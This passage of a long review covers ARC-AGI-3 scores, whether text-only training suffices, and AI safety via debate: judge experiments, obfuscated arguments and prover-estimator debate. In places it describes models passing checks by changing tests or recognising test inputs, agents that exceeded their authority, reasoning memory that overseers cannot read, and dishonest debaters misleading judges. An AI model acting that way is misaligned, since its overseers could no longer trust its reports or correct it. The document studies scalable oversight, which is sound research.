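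These results bear differently on the two versions of Hubinger's claim. DeepSeek-R1 worked entirely in text, which supports his restated claim that language is a rich enough environment, at least for mathematics and code. But its abilities didn't come from text prediction alone, which also supports Christiano's doubt about that objective. There is a similar gap on the foundation's own ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The foundation reported in 2026 that models with only pretraining still did poorly on them. Claude Opus 5, which reasons before it answers, scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

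### Whether a compiler is part of language

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a machine and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Learning from compilers and tests still counts as language-only training as defined earlier, but the model's reward doesn't depend on what people have written about programs. If every tutorial on the web made the same mistake about how a function rounds numbers, a model trained to predict tutorials would repeat it, while one that ran the function would get the correct result.

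Bender and Koller described unit tests as partial grounding, and this seems right for code. Code is about what a machine will do, and running it provides that information. Training on the results favours internal states that correspond structurally to the program's behaviour. It favours them because the information they carry is correct, which is close to what Coelho Mollo and Millière require for reference. The model can use what it has learned immediately, because the relevant action is writing code.

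This grounding doesn't extend to things outside the machine. A proof checker confirms only that each step follows from the ones before it, so it would accept a valid proof from the false premise that bread is heavier than lead. A test for bridge-design software compares the program's output with numbers that an engineer typed in. If the engineer got the strength of steel wrong, training will reward the same mistake. The test connects the program to the physical world only when those numbers come from a measurement.

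This may be enough for the use Hubinger had in mind, because much AI research consists of experiments on programs, and the results are already logged as numbers.

The Transmitter's *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* makes the bolder claim that a simulated world has grounded the words of AI agents. Robert Yang's company Altera connected ChatGPT to 1,000 agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build with blocks. The article argues that when one agent asks another for a pickaxe, both know what the word refers to in the game. That may be true of the game's pickaxe, but the model had learned the word from people who were mostly not talking about Minecraft, and it is hard to say why a simulated tool should give the word a meaning that their use of it did not.

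### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions, is a more direct test of learning by acting. The screen is a 64×64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player has to work out from the results what the objects do and how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on basic ideas, for instance that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and things fall. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted only games that at least two of them finished.

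The scoring rewards economy. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system needs a, the level scores (h/a)², up to a cap of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score zero. A low score can therefore mean that a system solved some levels slowly. These are scores on games that the foundation keeps from the public:

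| System | Result published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, revised in April | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes observations and actions between a game and a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Standard harness score of 62.7% is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface.

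Memory explains a good part of these scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates from the benchmark's official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same effect. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, while its Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

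Astra also learned quickly. Using the Provider Adapter at its highest effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It tracked the games in its own shorthand, noting, for example, its coordinates, what it was carrying and which way it faced. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and patrolling guards, and used a separate program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra thus built a structural correspondence from its own experiments and acted on it. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

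It is unclear how new the games were to these systems. The foundation suspects that developers had trained earlier models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. In one test, Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the codes those puzzles use, although its instructions mentioned neither the puzzles nor the codes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls similar targeting plausible for Opus 5 but unproven. On another researcher's private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Because the test games were private, Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions, but it could have practised on similar games.

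### Screens as text

The games' relevance to language depends on how the models received the screen. OpenAI writes that after each action, GPT-5.6 Sol received only a text representation of the frame and the level number. Each frame has 4,096 cells, and rows of these cells made up most of what the model read. ARC Prize also accepts models that can't process images. It doesn't specify the format for Astra, but Astra probably read text too, since it used the same benchmark software a few weeks later.

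If so, Astra worked out the rules of spatial games without seeing a picture of them. The text format doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for weaker models either. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University designed. The foundation concluded from this that neither perception nor the format was the limiting factor.

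But a printed grid is text only in the sense that any photograph can be written as a string of characters. People don't describe rooms to each other by listing the colours of 4,096 squares. The result shows that a capable system can observe and act through text, but not that it could have acquired its abilities from what people write to each other.

*DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilds five of the public games with short strings in place of grids to find out how much of the difficulty is spatial. The match is imperfect because some of the original puzzles depend on space in ways that the benchmark's designers couldn't express in a short string. *VISTA* (2026) presents the 25 public games visually to models that accept images. Both vary the input at test time, but deciding whether language is sufficient would require varying the training data.

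### How far frontier systems have left text behind

The leading systems can't provide that evidence, because their developers no longer train on text alone. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game Pokémon FireRed from images alone. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model operating computers and fixing problems that appear on screen, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. These abilities show that the models are not text-only systems, but they don't show how much of the training data was visual.

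The training objective has changed as well. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It also says it trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, such as a program that runs code. Astra's success therefore can't confirm that language is sufficient training data, let alone that predicting language is a sufficient training objective.

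The use of images in training doesn't refute the claim either. Developers add images because customers want systems that can read charts and use software, which would be reason enough even if images contributed nothing to reasoning. A text-only model with the same resources might do as well at mathematics, but a company has little commercial reason to build one just to find out. DeepSeek-R1 is closer to a text-only model, and it is good evidence that a model can make substantial progress in mathematics and code with text and a program that checks its answers, but much weaker evidence about subjects in which no program can do the checking.

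### What happens to the safety argument

Training on language was appealing partly because a system that only predicts text might have no goals to conceal. Checkable rewards train a model to get results, which removes much of this reassurance whether or not a compiler counts as language. A developer who turns such a model into a debater faces Kokotajlo's original dilemma, with code and mathematics in place of his video games. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their authority.

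Hubinger's argument from a known optimum doesn't apply here either. A perfect imitator gives the answers that a person with help would give, but a perfect test score shows only that a model passes the tests. It might do so by writing good software, by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs, or by changing the tests. Developers can add checks, but the optimum is then whatever passes all of them. Proof checkers leave less room for shortcuts because a formal statement fixes what counts as a proof, though someone still has to write a statement that captures what people wanted to know.

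Text was also attractive because people can read it. Astra's notes on one game include "hub q2 (8↓)", which a patient reader can decipher with the replay. Even ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. At the same effort setting, Astra scored 98.6% with that hidden memory and 62.7% when it had to rely on visible notes. Some of the difference comes from how the two harnesses handle long histories, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making memory readable. Still, a developer who insisted on readable memory would have given up 36 points on this test, which is the kind of competitive disadvantage that Kokotajlo expected safe methods to have.

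## Debate experiments in which the judge sees only part of the evidence

The judge in a debate learns everything through text, even if the debaters learned it in some other way. A developer could therefore train debaters on images, games or experiments and still supervise them in writing, if the judge can tell true reports from false ones. Researchers have tested whether judges can do this by showing the debaters a picture or a story and hiding it from the judge. A judge with no other access to the subject may be good enough if arguments alone lead it to the truth, but if it also needs evidence that nobody can fake, the developer has to supply a way to check that evidence.

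### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for instance the system that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, and training makes both systems better at winning. After training, users can take an answer without running the debate.

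In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. The judge may prefer Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because that concedes that Bali beats Alaska. The debate follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both sides choose their best moves, the result is evidence about the rest, much as one game between two Go professionals is evidence about which of them is better.

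The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, but they treat it as a claim to test for each kind of question. They also let debaters reveal small parts of material too large for the judge, such as one region of an enormous photograph of the sky. This works only if debaters can't fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

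### Debating with pixels

In their experiment, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a small neural network and the debaters' statements with pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. They first trained the judge to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

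In the debate, both players saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each, and the judge then chose between the two digits. Before each move, the players' software simulated 10,000 continuations and asked the judge how they would end, so the liar could exploit the judge's weaknesses thoroughly. These are the shares of pictures on which the judge got the digit right:

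| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The scoring makes up for the judge having to choose between only two digits instead of ten. For the last column, the researchers played a separate game against each of the nine possible lies, and a picture counted as a success only if the honest player won all nine. For the column before it, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. An honest player who had to move first then won only 51% of four-pixel games, hardly better than the result with random pixels. Requiring players to commit to an answer, the rule under which Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, therefore makes a large difference.

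In many of the successful lies, the dishonest player passed off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Players couldn't reveal black pixels, so the honest player had no way to show that part of the 8 was missing.

The judge did better than it did with random pixels, even though one player had chosen half the pixels it saw to mislead it. The players said nothing except which digit they were defending, so the whole gain came from the choice of pixels. This is weak evidence about debate in words, because a debater's statements can be false, unlike the pixels revealed here.

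Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a version in words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in front of a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and Alice says that one spot is its green eye. Bob says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she draws around the spot. If Bob insists that it is green there, they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice can reveal it and win.

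The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play, although they did not test this formally. If they are right, the judge needs to check very little, because a player whose opponent could expose a lie about any pixel has to be careful about all of them.

### Stories the judge can't read

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers mainly chose science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so that judges would not already know the answers. Debaters argued for the correct answer and for a tempting wrong one.

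Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to write a short argument for each answer, supported by up to three excerpts from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could always consult the story. For some questions they also saw the excerpts, and for others they saw both the excerpts and the arguments. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and careful readers had found it the most tempting. On these, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them.

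These arguments did not respond to each other, though much of a debate's usefulness comes from such responses. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not significant.

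Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them copied from the story. The website highlighted the copied passages, so the judge knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. They tried to maximise the score

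log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who stops at once with a probability of 50% scores −1, while one who reaches 90% after continuing twice scores about −0.25. The formula encourages judges to report what they really believe, and discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have read most of the story.

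Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a position similar to the judge's.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters and gave them a quotation tool. When a debater marks a passage as a quote, the software labels it verified if it exactly matches text in the story, and unverified otherwise. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had the best model write 16 versions of each argument and used a model that had not read the story to select the most convincing one.

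| Study | Judges | Experts | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

For comparison, Khan and colleagues' language model judge scored 92.5% when it had the story. Michael and colleagues estimated the same ceiling for people.

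GPT-4 debated poorly in the 2023 study. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced judges 40% of the time. Adding an opponent helps little when judges can already tell that a consultant is defending the wrong answer, as they usually could with GPT-4.

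It is less clear why these studies found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues did not. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues credit their longer debates, the judge's questions, and the fact that the judge couldn't read the story. The questions are probably not the reason, since Khan and colleagues' human judges did equally well with and without them. The baselines also differ, because judges who saw no arguments in the 2022 studies still had the excerpts and some time with the story, whereas Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had only the question and the two answers.

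### Quotes and arguments

The rise from 60% to 88% therefore includes whatever the judges learned from genuine quotes from the story. To separate this from the effect of the arguments, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 Turbo was both expert and judge. The judge did worst with only arguments, better with arguments and quotes, and best with only quotes. The arguments apparently made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. The researchers kept them in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

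A debate that uses only quotes is close to the pixel game, since both sides can choose which evidence to reveal but can't invent it. But a verified quote is harder to interpret than a pixel, because it proves only that the words occur in the story. One question in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* asked whether an alien ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's warning that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. A more useful quote appeared later in a counter-argument, where the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

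In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies, yet they were right more often. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater has a reason to supply that evidence. Michael and colleagues also suggest that judges can give some credit to a claim the opponent leaves unchallenged, as in the game about the cat, where Bob accepts the claimed colour of a pixel by not revealing it.

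Most of the gain therefore seems to come from evidence that the judge can check, chosen by two sides with opposite interests. The experiments provide little evidence that persuasive writing adds much to this. This conclusion relies heavily on one test with GPT-4 Turbo, and people may make better use of arguments than that model did. The size of the opponent's contribution is also somewhat uncertain in the human experiments, because Michael and colleagues did not introduce consultancy until months after they began collecting debates, and the difference between 84% and 74% is only just significant (p = 0.04).

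Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result was that judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This suggests that training debaters to win also favours the truth, as Irving and colleagues would hope. But the more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotes, so they may have won by documenting their claims better. When human judges made mistakes, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case, often by choosing quotes badly.

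Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. They expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Hiding a story from the judge makes the debaters better informed than the judge but not more intelligent. Irving and colleagues chose this kind of substitute for more intelligent debaters because in 2018 few AI systems could out-think a human judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks in which the weaker judge had the same information as the stronger debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models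 Do Not* (2026) describes their results on these tasks as mixed. This fits the view that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from debaters passing hidden evidence to the judge.

Debate beat consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also tried an open version, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. Judges followed the expert's choice less often when an opponent argued against it, so training on the judge's decisions would be less likely to reinforce the expert's mistakes.

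Two studies from 2026 are more favourable to debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and debate helps it decide which answers to reward. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded judges' beliefs before a debate on a difficult task in which the human judges had no expertise. Debate led people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgments. Khan and colleagues had also found that people were better judges than language models. Experiments with automated judges may therefore underestimate debate, but a developer who needs human judges would have to pay for their time, making the method less competitive.

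### Pictures described to a judge that reads only text

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) describes experiments in which models that can see an image debate before a judge that reads only text. The debaters were four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter language model derived from DeepSeek-R1, so its only disadvantage relative to the debaters was that it couldn't see the images. The questions came from three benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about pictures, mathematics problems with diagrams, and college-level problems in many subjects.

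Two models debated a question only if they had given different answers, and each defended its own, so neither had to argue for an answer it hadn't given. Each debater also wrote a detailed description of the picture. After two rounds, the judge listed the debaters' claims and scored each one from 1 to 3 for relevance, plausibility and credibility. It kept the claims with top scores, then checked whether they agreed with that debater's own description. All the judge's information about the picture came from the debaters, so it had no equivalent of a verified quote.

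The researchers report accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another:

| Model | Model alone | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two debaters would have given the right answer about 42% of the time, the average of the first column of figures. The judge averaged about 59% in debates, so it could often tell who was right without seeing anything. But Molmo-O's gain of almost 29 points came mostly because its opponents were usually better. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL, the best debater, is more informative. The judge improved on that model's own answers by 5.5 points, and on consultancy by less than one point. The researchers also report that results got worse when one debater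 was far more accurate than the other.

One of their sample judgments shows how a judge can assess a debater without seeing the picture. The question was whether there were fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counted two grey cars and one minivan but concluded that there were fewer cars, and its description of the picture had mentioned only clouds and sky. Anyone who can count and compare two texts would distrust this debater.

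Consistency is less useful to the judge in another sample debate, about a map that uses darker shades for states with more hospital beds. Both debaters reversed their claims between rounds about whether New Jersey or Georgia was darker. The judge can see that both are unreliable but can't determine either state's shade from the transcript. A more capable liar would also avoid such contradictions. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the picture.

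The judge may also have answered some questions without help from the debaters. One of the college-level problems asks how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A judge that knows the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that the oxygen runs out after four molecules. Adhikari and Lapata report no score for the judge without debaters, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from debate and how much from a larger model's knowledge and reasoning.

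The researchers then turned the judge's explanations into training examples, worded as if the writer could see the picture. They trained an older model, LLaVA-1.5, on these examples and tested it on benchmarks excluded from its training. Explanations from debates raised its average score from 45.3% to 52.1%, while those from consultancies lowered it to 43.4%. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy. A text-only model thus helped vision-language models answer questions about pictures, although the smaller models may only have learned to imitate a larger one.

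For future work, Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the judge partial access to the picture. Even a small part could settle the dispute about the map, since the judge would only need to compare one spot in New Jersey with one in Georgia.

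## Debate about knowledge that is hard to put into words

The debaters who argued about the map could say exactly what they disagreed about. Debate is harder to use when a system knows an answer but can't explain it, as an experienced doctor might recognise a disease before she can say how. A model that learned from images, games or experiments may have a lot of knowledge like this.

### Irving's case for natural language

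Irving and colleagues used pixels in their first experiment because images were easier to work with. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that debate in natural language was more important, because people use language to discuss abstract concepts and subtle moral ones. If a company asks what it should do next, the debaters may have to argue about ethics and strategy, which they can't do by revealing pixels.

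He also said he didn't expect "magic in decision making". If a very smart person had a better way to answer a question, he would expect that person to be able to explain the reasoning instead of asking him to take it on faith. He admitted that the explanation might be a rationalisation and not how the person actually reached the answer. But a good argument is still good if someone finds it afterwards, so debate may tolerate some rationalisation.

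He gave a more practical reason in 2022, in the AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He thought people would need language to tell a system what they want, whatever its task, so researchers who started with language tasks would have fewer things to get right at once. He expected later work to combine language with other methods.

His main example is a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The judge knows some computer science but nothing about this field. Suppose the dishonest debater defines NP as the problems that fast randomised computers can solve. The honest debater points to the Wikipedia entry and the judge looks up the definition, which ends the debate.

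A better liar stays closer to the truth and says only that quantum computers can solve everything in NP. The honest debater asks for an algorithm. A liar who answers that there might be one will probably lose, so the liar has to invent one. The honest debater keeps asking about the details until the mistake is isolated in a piece of algebra, which the judge can check by hand or with software. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, so the honest debater wins by showing that this one doesn't work.

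Irving played the honest side in an informal test of this debate. The judge misunderstood his framing of the question early on, and nobody noticed, which made his case much harder to argue. He concluded that judges should probably speak during a debate. This is still a favourable example for debate, because textbooks already state the relevant knowledge in words and symbols.

### A diagnosis without a reason

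Irving raised the opposite case himself. Someone who has studied years of weather records might say that it just feels like it's going to rain tomorrow, and debate has no good way to use such a judgement. He worried that this could make debate uncompetitive with other machine learning, which is very good at finding patterns.

A hypothetical example shows how the honest side could lose a debate. A hospital trains a model on a million scans, each labelled with whether the patient turned out to have a disease. The model becomes very accurate, but it can't name any feature it relies on. One copy, Alice, says a new patient has the disease. Another copy, Bob, has to argue that the patient doesn't, although he recognises the disease too.

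The judge asks Alice for her reason, and she says that the scan resembles those of patients who had the disease. Bob lists the signs that doctors usually look for and says that none is present, which the judge confirms. Alice could make up a feature, but Bob would find healthy patients who have it. A careful judge will probably choose Bob, and training will then reward the wrong answer.

Alice lost because she couldn't state her reason, but she might do better by citing her record. If the hospital had set aside 1,000 scans with known outcomes, and the model had classified 960 of them correctly, the judge could check some of these at random. Irving described a similar shortcut for questions about averages. Two debaters who disagree about the average height of everyone in the world could keep dividing the population in half and arguing about one of the halves, which would take about 33 steps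 for 8 billion people. Alternatively, one debater could state a figure and receive a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the height of a randomly chosen person. The true average has the lowest expected penalty, so the debater does best by stating it.

A track record helps less with a single diagnosis. Bob can say that this patient is unlike those in the test, and Alice may be unable to explain why the difference doesn't matter. The record also supports the model's original answer, so the judge could have used that answer without a debate.

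A different problem arises if Alice can state her reason but the judge can't check it. Suppose she says that the tissue in one corner of the scan is slightly coarser than normal. A judge who reads only text can't confirm this, and one who can see the scan might not notice the difference or know what it means. Software that measures coarseness would help, and so would a judge with medical training.

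Other disputes require an experiment to settle. Alice and Bob could agree that the tissue is coarse but disagree about whether it is a tumour or a scar. If the two look the same on a scan, even a judge with perfect eyesight needs a biopsy to decide. Irving wanted a debater to be able to win by admitting ignorance when people can't answer a question reliably. That rule might at least lead the judge to order the biopsy.

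In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano draw a related distinction between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from patterns in data. Debate is mainly a way to check the first kind. They think experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. In a comment on the post, Barnes gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner.

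Barnes suggested that imitative generalisation might fill this gap. This method searches for written guidance that would help people make the predictions themselves. For the scans, this might be a set of notes that lets a doctor recognise the disease. She discussed the method in AXRP (2021) as an addition to debate. Imitative generalisation would help Alice only if someone can put what the model learned into words at a manageable length.

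### What the complexity results assume

The mathematical results about debate seem much more promising. They concern a judge with polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. With one expert, such a judge can answer questions in NP, because the expert supplies a solution and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

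A typical PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. Proving this directly means dealing with every possible reply. Ten turns with 100 options each give 100^10, or 10^20, possible games. In a debate, the judge looks at only one of them. If the first player can force a win, a perfect first player will win that game. Otherwise, a perfect opponent will stop the first player from winning.

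Barnes, Christiano and others later extended the result to NEXP, the larger class from Hubinger's comparison of debate and HCH, by adding cross-examination, which came out of 2019 work at OpenAI that they describe in *Writeup*. Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from changing the meaning of a claim to suit each challenge. Suppose a debater says a shipping container is light enough for a small crane and strong enough for a heavy load. The debater then says the container is aluminium when the opponent questions its weight, but steel when the opponent questions its strength.

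Under cross-examination, the software saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes the claim. The opponent can later ask this copy what the container is made of, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent is disputing. The debater therefore has to settle all the details in advance, even if there are too many to write down. This extends debate to problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

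Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that the judge has the whole problem and gets the last step right. In the game, the judge knows the rules and can see who won. For the diagnosis, the judge would need to have the scan and be able to recognise the disease in whatever small part of it the debate ended on. The theorems therefore show how much reasoning the debaters can do for the judge, but they don't apply to a judge who can't see the scan.

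### Flaws that neither side can find

The limited computing power of real debaters matters a great deal. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A dishonest debater can defend a false claim F with a general recipe from formal logic. The debater picks a statement A that nobody can easily decide, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. Exactly one assertion is therefore wrong, but the honest debater doesn't know which to attack. The dishonest debater can split each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 assertions is wrong, so an honest debater who picks one at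 random will almost certainly pick a true one.

It doesn't help the judge much if the honest debater objects that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a long and correct argument. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases, since whichever step anyone checks is fine. In the physics debates, some honest arguments had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side. Barnes and Christiano thought it unreasonable to expect that much confidence.

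This problem is worse when a debater can't put what she knows into words. An expert might know from experience that an argument is wrong, or that a correct argument is the kind in which a mistake would be easy to find. If she can't convey this to the judge, her experience won't help her win.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish little more than arguments they could have checked in full. Debaters restricted to polynomial time let the judge decide only problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can toss coins and makes occasional mistakes. Most of debate's apparent power had come from assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

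*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps to win, even if the liar uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, so they can no longer skip most of it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcut but gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of these and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and so on, until they reach something that a person can judge.

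Apart from a scaling factor, Alice's reward for each round is

s × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's probability and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of s is 1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob receives the opposite reward. In the last round, human judgement determines the outcome. In earlier rounds, the software draws it at random using Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims, so Alice gains if his estimates contradict each other.

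Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with four claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is wrong but not which. In the older protocol, Bob would have to guess which one. In the newer one, he can give each claim a 75% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. If Alice says that 75% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so she has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates, even though he hasn't found the flaw in her argument.

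Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average gain close to zero and needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. The factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide arguments into only a few claims at a time.

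An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ·ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

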